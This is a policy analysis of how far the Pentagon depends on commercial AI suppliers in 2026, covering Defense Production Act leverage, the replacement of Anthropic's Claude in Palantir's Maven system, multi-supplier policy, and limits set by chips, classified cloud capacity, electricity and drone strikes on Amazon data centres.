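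A House bill would extend the act for five years but let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, and the Senate had no matching bill by August. The restriction may be weaker than it sounds, because presidents themselves declare national emergencies.

### Prestige, clearances and political favour

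A Pentagon contract can be worth more to a developer than the Pentagon pays for it. Banks and hospitals may take a classified deployment as a sign that a product is secure. Dubach says the government pays for Palantir's technology and vouches for it, while commercial sales justify the company's share price. Official disapproval can have the opposite effect, as when Anthropic's designation worried its business customers.

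However, military work can damage a developer's reputation among its own staff. jhallard points out that many leading researchers are already rich and care more about a laboratory's mission than about another million dollars. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can move to a rival at will. For a company that depends on a few such people, losing them could easily cost more than a $200 million contract brings in. The protests at Google in 2018 put this kind of pressure on the company, and the quieter reaction in 2026 suggests that the pressure has weakened, at least for now.

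Security clearances give the government more bargaining power at the start of a relationship with a firm, because only the government can grant them. Dubach puts the average processing time at 243 days and estimates that employers have at least 500,000 unfilled jobs for cleared workers. A new firm has to wait and spend money before it can compete for classified work. Once a few companies have cleared staff and facilities, the same delay protects them from new rivals, and the Pentagon has fewer other suppliers it can threaten to use. Faster clearances would probably improve the Pentagon's bargaining position more than tougher negotiation would.

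Political favour is harder to measure but may matter most to the largest companies. They want electricity, permits, export licences and friendly regulation, and each can be worth far more than a military contract. In June, the administration's export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, which showed how much a regulatory decision can hurt a developer.

Recent uses of the Defense Production Act show how an administration can distribute favours in the name of defence. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) describes a conventional use, after the war with Iran had depleted American stocks of munitions. But the Energy Department has also drawn on a $1 billion fund under the act to support coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that officials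 announced several of these awards alongside Republican politicians in contested districts shortly before the midterm elections. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for the act for fiscal 2027, mainly for goods such as chemicals, minerals and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If Congress approves close to that amount, officials will have much more to offer companies that cooperate, which might include AI developers that need power for their data centres. The military would not fully control this leverage, because it belongs mainly to the White House, whose aims may differ from what commanders need. A company that earns favour from one president can also lose it under the next.

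## How hard it is to replace a model supplier

A customer's threat to leave a supplier is credible only if the customer can leave. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its use, is the best available evidence on how hard that is. Officials and Palantir say the military moved nearly all of its classified work to other developers' models in about seven months, faster than many users had expected. Over the same period, the military became more committed to Palantir, whose software had brought Claude onto classified networks.

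### The removal of Claude

Officials expected separating from Anthropic to be difficult even before they ordered it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that one official conceded Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals lagged slightly behind it in government uses. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported a senior official's prediction that disentangling the military and Anthropic would be very painful.

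Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the removal order, which press reports date to 6 March. It gave the department and its contractors 180 days, until 2 September, to comply. According to CBS News, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, among others, and only Davies could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that she would consider them "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical missions with no viable alternative.

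Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", perhaps because Judge Lin had suspended the government's measures in March.

Reports from the spring suggest that the Pentagon would find Anthropic's models hard to replace. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff and contractors quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch,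 and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Users estimated that the full replacement could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, but this was a statement of policy and did not describe how well a replacement worked. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

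Later official accounts are much more positive, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In August, officials told the New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the government version of Claude now ran on other models. (The article also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.) But on 10 September, Emil Michael gave Vincent and other reporters a lower figure of about 90%, with the rest due by the end of the month. He added that Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The two figures may measure different things, such as the number of systems and the amount of work. The last 10% could also include the hardest cases.

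The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final count. The appeals court ruling of 25 September removed one reason to wait. On 11 October Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on television that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but he also sells the software that is supposed to make such changes easy. Two weeks later Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but they supported this with links to reports from March, which are weak evidence about October. The Pentagon probably did move nearly all of its classified work, including Maven, off Claude.

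In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to stand by, a pause that a Pentagon official called temporary. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relies on a single language model.

The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos in August on what officials called an "experimental" basis. Senior agency officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. This suggests that how hard a model is to replace depends a great deal on the task. Several models could take over Claude's work in Maven, but the agency apparently saw no adequate substitute for Mythos at the time.

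It is much less clear whether the military lost any capability in the switch, or how much the switch cost. Michael said it had "been great", that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that they found Grok much faster than either. The comparison probably favours the replacements, because the Pentagon had presumably stopped installing new versions of Claude while OpenAI kept improving ChatGPT. Neither Michael nor Sankar gave test results. A proper test would run the same tasks on the old and new systems and compare errors, speed and staff time. No such comparison is public, and neither is the amount spent on engineers, testing and new licences.

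The case is also unusual, so other militaries should be careful about applying the seven-month figure to themselves. The Pentagon already had contracts with three rival developers, whose models were improving quickly, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. A ministry without other suppliers under contract would need longer. But the Pentagon made the change during operations in Iran and began with only one frontier model on its classified networks, so a calmer and better prepared switch might be quicker.

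### What a switch involves

A language model takes in text and returns text, so a programmer can sometimes replace one with another by changing a few lines of code. Most of the work of switching is in adapting everything that people have built around the model.

Engineers usually start with the prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do and how to present its answer. They adjust these by trial and error to suit one model. Another model may respond differently to the same words, or return a paragraph where the next program needs a list. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported on 4 March that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows its builders had created with Claude.

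Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are more sensitive to a change of model because errors add up. Suppose a task has ten steps, any error ruins the result, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete it about 74% of the time. Someone who only asks a chatbot occasional questions might never notice the difference between those two models.

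The team then has to test the new model on tasks with known answers. A replacement can be better on average but worse at an important task, such as reading damaged documents in a particular language. Testing may also explain part of the gap between the users' 18 months and the officials' seven. Capacity lists revalidating every system that depends on Claude as part of the work. Officials have not said whether they count a system as moved when the new model starts answering requests or only after it passes the tests that the old one passed.

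Security approval seems to have caused much of the early delay. Someone has to install the model on approved hardware inside the classified network, and security staff have to approve the installation and its connections to other systems. Michael said in May that this was why he could not "just turn on a few other models". Palantir and Anthropic had a long head start because they had announced their own classified service in November 2024. Much of this work only has to be done once, so a later move between already approved models should go faster.

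The work needed to connect a new model to existing data depends on who built the connections. An office that linked the old model directly to its own databases may have to rebuild each link, while most connections that run through an integrator's software can stay in place.

Finally, staff have to change their habits. People learn how to phrase requests to a particular model and when to distrust its answers, and some of that knowledge stops being useful when the model changes. The users who planned to return to Claude probably preferred it partly because it was better and partly because they were used to it.

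### Maven changed models and kept Palantir

The Maven Smart System, one of several products of Project Maven, displays drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user can carry out a strike from start to finish within the system. Image-recognition software marks a possible target in live video with a yellow box. The user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

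The system needs many data connections. The version at US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, but this is only a rough guide because it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

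Language models, added later, let analysts question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and consult the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited the language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform sends requests to a language model and returns the answers. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in March, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." Palantir says its software works with many models, and its commercial customers can choose from a catalogue. But the choice was very limited on classified networks, and Claude powered all of Maven's language features until the Pentagon ordered its removal.

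Replacing Palantir would be a much larger job than replacing Claude. A new integrator would have to connect to the same data sources, rebuild the map and the strike workflows, win security approval for all of it and retrain tens of thousands of people, probably while operations continued. It might also have to convert the data out of Palantir's ontology, the scheme that defines what counts as a vehicle, a unit or a target and how these relate. In the CNAS essay, Joshua Marcuse warns about "vendor-locked ontologies". He does not name Palantir, but his warning would apply here. His employer, Google, could gain if agencies followed his advice.

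Palantir is also harder to replace because the Pentagon only licenses Maven from it, so it cannot simply hand the software to another company to maintain. Toh and Mullins call data the new dependency, because the platform holds information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools for generating targets from it.

The Pentagon has meanwhile strengthened its commitment to Maven. On 9 March, three days after the date of the order to remove Claude, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

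The military may be keeping Maven on its merits, so its continued use doesn't prove lock-in. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Lock-in would be clearer if the Pentagon wanted a better or cheaper rival and could not adopt it. That has apparently happened with cloud services. Toh and Mullins link to a 2025 report about a custom Navy cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

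| Layer | What leaving the supplier involves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a chat window | Choosing another model and learning its habits | GenAI.mil now offers three developers' models |
| Model inside a workflow or agent | Rewriting prompts, testing, security approval | The Pentagon says it moved Maven off Claude within months |
| Integrator | Rebuilding workflows and retraining users | The Pentagon kept Palantir and made Maven a permanent programme |
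| Data platform | Converting data and rebuilding connections | No public example of a military move away from Palantir's platform |
| Cloud | Moving or rebuilding the systems that run on it | A Navy cloud reportedly could not leave Azure without a rebuild |

### GenAI.mil and the multi-supplier policy

The Pentagon's other large AI service, GenAI.mil, depends much less on an integrator. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs the portal, where staff can ask a model questions, upload documents and build simple agents with little or no programming. Marcuse reports that by August they had created 100,000 agents and processed more than 11 million documents.

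Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August, so someone who drafts plans in a chat window can now change supplier easily. Moving the agents would be harder. Gemini was the only model on the portal when staff built those 100,000 agents, so presumably all of them ran on it. If Google left, or the Pentagon barred it, the people who made the agents would have to adapt and check each one they still needed, and most of them are probably not engineers. Many of the agents may be trivial or abandoned, but nobody has said how many.

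The portal's limitations keep this dependence fairly shallow for now. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API, which would let other software send requests to a model, and that it cannot work inside an email inbox. The official also said users could not build agents there, which conflicts with Marcuse's count unless the complaint was about agents that act in other systems. The official pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and most of the difference may come from the missing connections rather than the model. Adding those connections would make GenAI.mil more useful but would also make its models harder to remove.

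Michael argues for using several suppliers because a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave the military with a worse model, a risk that exists regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. Sankar says people who build applications in Maven can now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The open-weight models add some protection, since a developer cannot withdraw a copy that the military has already installed. New versions from an approved supplier also seem to arrive quickly. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

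The policy protects the military less if the models are good at different things. Michael has said they may converge, but in March he also listed their separate strengths, including coding for Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and robotics for Gemini. In September he again said that each had different attributes depending on the mission. Teams will build each task around the model that does it best, and the department could then have many small dependencies instead of one large one. That would still be an improvement, because losing a supplier would disrupt fewer tasks. But each of those tasks would need new prompts and tests before another model could take over.

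A team has a real fallback only if it keeps a second model tested and ready for the same task. This costs money every year, so it probably makes sense for targeting and intelligence work but not for most paperwork. The second model won't help if both models run on the same cloud and that cloud goes down.

### A design for replaceable models

The most detailed proposal for making models replaceable comes from Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They accept that armed forces will go on buying commercial models and want to stop that dependence from giving suppliers control over decisions. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things:

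- which model outputs may inform which operations;
- which model or human reviewer receives each task;
- when to upgrade a model, keep the current version or return to an old one;
- what the system refuses to do, and when it refers a case to someone more senior;
- the records that let investigators reconstruct what happened;
- final approval of any action, especially the use of force.

A military can have a person approve every strike and still lack this control, because a supplier may have shaped the options the person sees. Wei and Shu describe five ways this can happen, none of which requires bad intent. A supplier can build restrictions into its model or terms of service, change the model in an update, withdraw it or threaten to, or keep its workings hidden. Staff can also come to treat the way a dominant model behaves as normal.

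The design has six layers. The first labels incoming data with its source and reliability. In the second, one or more models produce summaries, warnings or options. The third, which the state controls, chooses the model for each task, switches to a fallback when necessary and converts every answer into a common format. The fourth applies the state's own rules and sends difficult cases to human reviewers. The fifth blocks any serious action that lacks authorised approval. The sixth keeps records and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

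Commercial suppliers would provide models for the second layer only. The common format is the main reason these models could be replaced, because software further along the chain would not need to change when the model does. Wei and Shu also want every system to have a plan for working with a weaker model or none at all. Before buying, officials would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. For alliances, Wei and Shu recommend shared standards for records, rules and human approval, so that different countries could use different models.

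By this standard, the Pentagon's switch in 2026 only partly succeeded. The Pentagon replaced the model, but Palantir owns the software that passes requests to models in Maven. Officials may have enough control over that software in practice, through their contract or their own staff, but Wei and Shu would still want the state to own it.

The proposal remains untested, and Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no prototype, trial or cost estimate. They also treat some of the underlying methods, part of a framework they call the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets. This is awkward in a paper about reducing dependence on systems that a state cannot inspect, although the public outline can be assessed on its own.

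Several problems seem likely in practice. A common format could prevent the military from using the strengths for which it chose a particular model. The state's own software can add restrictions, but it cannot remove refusals that a model learned in training. It can only send the request to a different model, which doesn't help if they all refuse. Records can capture a model's inputs and answers, but not necessarily why it gave those answers.

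Someone also has to write and maintain the layer that manages the models. If a contractor does it, the military may come to depend on the contractor instead of a model developer, much as it depends on Palantir. If the government does it, it will need engineers of the kind Mullins says it has been losing for decades, and Wei and Shu do not estimate how many.

Officials could test the central claim at modest cost by switching off one supplier's model without warning and measuring how long each team took to recover, how many more errors it made and which tasks stopped altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states that depend on foreign models run such tests regularly. The Pentagon had 180 days to replace Claude, and then extra time, while the old model kept working, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if a supplier suddenly became unavailable.

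## Where dependence on chips, cloud and power binds

A military can have several models tested and ready and still lose them all at once, because they may share a data centre, a type of chip and a power supply. By May 2026 the Pentagon was short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said his biggest fear was now whether the department could keep up with demand from its own users, rather than the adversary, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. American technology companies own vast numbers of AI chips, but nearly all of the chips are in buildings not approved for secret data.

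### Training a model and running it

Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Training takes weeks or months on a very large cluster of chips, which developers own or rent and would need even without military customers. The military receives the finished model. A shortage of training chips would delay the next model for all customers, including the Pentagon.

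The military needs its own computing capacity to run AI models (inference) for classified work. For unclassified work, it can use much the same data centres as other customers. Its classified networks never connect to the public internet, so a supplier has to copy the model onto chips inside a separate, guarded facility. A commercial cloud can lend one customer's idle chips to another, but an isolated network has only its own chips to meet peak demand, so the military must either pay for spare capacity or ration use.

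According to Stanley, during the war with Iran commanders used the Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, network use rose fourfold, and AI agents processed 894 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a day. That averages about 10,000 tokens a second, which is probably modest beside a large commercial service, although use would have been higher at busy times. The Pentagon's difficulty seems to have been a lack of chips in approved buildings rather than the size of its total needs.

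### From an analyst's question to the chip factory

A model's answer to an analyst on a secret network depends on at least five layers of supply. Most of the times in this table are rough estimates based on how long design, construction and approval usually take.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Time to add another | When users would notice a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited data centre | Four cloud companies | Probably a year or more for a new building | At once |
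| Accelerators | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and Amazon as alternatives | Months to adapt a model to another firm's chip, years to design a new chip | Slowly, as chips fail or new models outgrow them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Several years | Slowly, through a shortage of new accelerators |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | More than four years for TSMC's first Arizona plant | Slowly, for the same reason |
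| Electricity | Usually one local grid | Often several years for a large new supply | Once the backup fuel runs out |

The analyst's request goes to a data centre that security officials have approved for secret work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* values at $9 billion. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Even with funding, the agencies would wait a long time for Amazon and other providers to build facilities for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need enormous amounts of electricity and special liquid cooling. A company cannot quickly convert a commercial building,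 because a classified one must be physically separate and follow stricter security rules.

Accelerators, the processors that run AI models, caused the most visible trouble in 2026. In the spring, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies struggled to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks because those versions needed Grace Blackwell chips. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, therefore let the NSA keep using Mythos even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

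The shortage may also have helped Anthropic in negotiations, because an agency is in a poor position to insist on terms when few of the newest models run on the chips it has. Officials said in May that they were finalising a classified contract that left out the any-lawful-use term and kept the model away from Americans' data. However, the spy agencies gave up little by agreeing, since they already work under tight legal limits on collecting information about Americans. The shortage may have eased by September, when Vincent reported Emil Michael as saying that Maven users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT. But Maven and the spy agencies may use different networks, so the agencies may still have lacked the newer models.

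An accelerator can work only as fast as its memory supplies data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. The model's parameters have to fit in that memory. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator, has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of such a model would need at least 13 H100s, not counting the memory needed for an analyst's documents. Each copy can serve only a limited number of people at a time. Three companies make nearly all of this memory and sell it to the accelerator makers, so the Pentagon depends on firms with which it may have no contract.

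TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced chips in 2023, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, according to Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A newcomer would need longer, because TSMC already knew the process. Manufacturers also have to package and test each chip, and the United States had only about 5% of the outsourced market for that work.

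If Taiwan were blockaded, the chips already in a classified data centre would keep working, but the military could not add many more and would have to compete with every other buyer for the remaining stock. Losing the data centre or its power would end the service much sooner than a blockade would.

### The military's place in the chip queue

The military is a small customer for chips, as it is for AI models. Aviation Week reported in 2023 that the Pentagon accounted for about 1% of world demand. In *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, Bean and Kuehn put military and aerospace sales in 2023 at between $6.84 billion and $25 billion, or 1.3% to 4.7% of a $526.8 billion market. Their figures cover aerospace as well as defence, and buyers in every country, so the Pentagon's share is presumably near the bottom of that range or below it.

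Small buyers waited a long time for chips during the shortage that began in the pandemic. Mercury Systems, which supplies electronics for the F-35 fighter and the Patriot missile system, still faced waits of 36 to 99 weeks for advanced chips in March 2023. A month later its chief executive reported waits of 13 to 78 weeks and did not expect much further improvement until the second half of the company's next financial year.

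Since 2003, the Pentagon has tried to protect itself with "trusted foundries", domestic plants it has vetted to make sensitive chips. By 2021 those plants made only about 2% of the devices in military systems, according to CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense* (2022). One of them was a former IBM plant in New York. Its new owner, GlobalFoundries, dropped development of a leading process because less advanced chips looked more profitable, which left the Pentagon without a domestic source at that level. CSIS quotes an American chip producer who complained decades ago that the military wanted chips in "twos and threes" while the industry wanted to sell an infinite number.

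AI accelerators differ from most weapons chips because the military can use the same ones as a bank, so it benefits from the huge sums that civilian buyers pay for design and production. A missile may need a decades-old design or one that withstands radiation, and few other buyers want either. Aviation Week put the cost of designing one advanced chip at about $500 million. Apple can spread that over hundreds of millions of phones, whereas a chip designed only for the F-35 would have had fewer than 1,000 aircraft to spread it over at the time.

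Companies will therefore make AI chips without prompting from the military, but the military still has to pay for them in time and find somewhere to house them, and larger customers may buy the supply first. In the 2026 shortage, the military's planning had failed because agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities that could house the new chips. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could move the Pentagon up the queue for chips, but it would still need an accredited data centre to put them in.

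### The Pentagon's plans to buy its own

The administration's quickest measure was to move $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity for the intelligence agencies. It also approved a secret request for another $9 billion, which still needed congressional approval when the New York Times reported it in May.

The Pentagon has a larger plan of its own, called the AI Arsenal. It asked for $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 to build secure, government-owned data centres at several sites and fill them with accelerators, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Budget documents describe a move from "scattered clusters" of chips to one organised portfolio. This would address a complaint by McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, who wrote in December 2025 that access to chips varied widely across the department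 and that nobody had a clear picture of who needed what. He proposed a single command to manage computing like any other scarce military resource.

The request is large even by the industry's standards, at about 13% of Amazon's planned investment for 2026. But much of the money may never arrive. In its total budget request, the Pentagon assumed that Congress would pass about $350 billion in defence funding through reconciliation, a special procedure outside the normal annual spending bills. A $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" depends entirely on that funding, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* points out. The line may be part of the AI Arsenal or come on top of it.

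Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, Senate appropriators were playing down the chances of such a bill. The $4.2 billion line is a new programme, so stopgap funding could also delay it.

Chips are also of little use without software to run on them. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that commands mostly pay for AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs. The war with Iran had drained those accounts, and the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June contained no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit if Congress added such money. Still, his account fits the cuts to training and flight hours that the Navy's top officer described.

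If Congress paid for the whole AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would depend less on cloud companies. It would still need chips from Nvidia or a rival, most of them made by TSMC, and developers to supply the models. It would also have to keep buying chips, because Nvidia typically releases a new one every year and a new model can soon require it, as happened in the spring of 2026.

### Electricity and the offer of nine Army bases

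Data centres compete for power with homes, factories and one another. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes two determinations that President Trump issued under the Defense Production Act in April 2026. In one, he found that the strained electric grid was a growing threat to national defence and declared grid equipment and its supply chains essential. In the other, he found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects needed for defence. Such findings clear the way for federal money, but the equipment still has to be made and connected.

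Sofi's main example is PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia. Developers there plan data centres that would draw 48.5 gigawatts, roughly 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. The region also has 55% of American titanium capacity, half of aluminium capacity and 31% of steel capacity. In a major war, the military would need more electricity from the same grid for arms factories, as well as power for the data centres that run its models.

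Some of the planned demand will never appear, because developers often ask several utilities about the same project. Customers can pay for it anyway. PJM buys generating capacity up to three years ahead, and its market monitor calculated that data centres accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion in one auction, nearly all of it for data centres that were not yet operating. Price limits affected the calculation, so the figure is an imperfect measure of what data centres cost other customers, but it helps explain the political resistance. Within three months of the April determinations, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. Sofi argues that no single authority can settle who bears the risk, because federal regulators oversee the wholesale market and states mostly oversee retail prices.

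In late November 2026 the Army offered private companies unused land for power plants and data centres. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists the nine sites:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington
- Fort Bragg in North Carolina
- Fort Hood in Texas
- Fort McCoy in Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker in Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky
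- Tooele Army Depot in Utah
- Sierra Army Depot in California

The leases would run for 25 years with a possible extension, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027. The Army prefers a power plant and a data centre together and will consider a power plant alone, but data centres alone "will not be considered", according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

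These conditions suggest that the Army wants reliable electricity at least as much as computing. A base would gain backup power from any of the commercial data centres the notice describes, but a centre would relieve the shortage on classified networks only if its owner built secure rooms, won accreditation and sold the military time on the chips.

Companies are interested in working with the Army. An earlier call for ideas, which also covered manufacturing, drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). Local opposition could still slow the data centre projects. About three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area in an August poll (cited by Cook). In June, House appropriators added language to the defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in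 on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

### Three models on one cloud

A shared cloud can undo the benefit of having several models. Suppose a headquarters keeps three models ready for the same task, and each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then unavailable together 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or about one hour a year.

If all three models run on one cloud that is down 1% of the time, they all fail whenever the cloud does. The headquarters then has no model about 1% of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125), or 89 hours a year.

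| Arrangement | Time with no model available | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, nothing shared | 0.0125% | 1 |
| Three models on one cloud | 1.01% | 89 |
| Four models on one cloud | 1.00% | 88 |
| Three models, each on two independent clouds | 0.02% | 2 |

Adding a fourth model would prevent about an hour of downtime a year, while adding a second cloud would prevent about 87 hours. The percentages are invented, and a well-run cloud should be down much less than 1% of the time. But with these three models, the cloud would cause most of the complete outages unless it was down for less than about an hour a year.

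Cloud providers are not fully independent of each other, because two companies may use the same Nvidia chips, draw on the same power grid or depend on the same military network. One fault could then affect both.

The Pentagon has agreements with four cloud companies and could spread its most important work among them, but it is unclear how far it has done so. Using three models would address Michael's main worry, that a sole supplier might fall behind, even if all three ran on a single cloud. The department could therefore carry out its multi-supplier policy in full and still be exposed to an outage at one cloud company.

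### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

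Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one data centre fails, others take over its work. Drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at the same time, which left much less spare capacity. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but no defences against drones.

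Early assessments were fairly positive. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*, published in March, argued that the systems that kept running were those their owners had distributed most intelligently, and that a single site would have failed completely. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the lasting damage Amazon reported six months later. Amazon could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and the whole Bahrain region was in effect offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Distribution did help, as The Strategist argued, but it protected only customers who had put copies beyond the reach of the attack.

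Nobody has shown that the strikes harmed military operations. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the buildings did any military work, and RUSI, the London defence institute, thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. On 11 March an Iranian news agency listed dozens more sites as suitable targets, including Microsoft and Google data centres. According to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, the United States also struck an Iranian data centre.

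Military use of a data center can endanger its civilian customers even when an attacker only suspects it. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that only commercial providers can currently handle data on the scale armed forces need, and that mixing military and civilian work in one building raises the risk for both. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the very large AI campuses now under construction to become high-value targets. A campus on an American base would be better protected than one in a suburb, but an enemy could also justify attacking it more easily.

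Joshua Marcuse of Google argues that commercial clouds are harder for an enemy to disable than the military's own. Events in the Gulf support this for unclassified work, which a customer can move to another country within days. Classified work can move only to another accredited site with unused chips, and the Pentagon was short of such sites in 2026. Unless the Pentagon pays for spare capacity in several places, its classified models will probably be less resilient than the workloads of Amazon's ordinary business customers.

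### How far smaller models would help

Much of this shortage comes from wanting the largest and newest models. An open-weight model with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so it fits easily on a single H100. It could run in an older accredited building that lacks liquid cooling, or on a server in a headquarters that has lost its connection. The military could install as many copies as its hardware allowed.

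The Pentagon already has some of what it needs. Stanley said it would draw on the open-weight developers among the companies it signed up in May for classified work. Summarising a report or sorting messages probably doesn't need a frontier model. Mythos also shows that a developer can make even a very capable model run on older chips.

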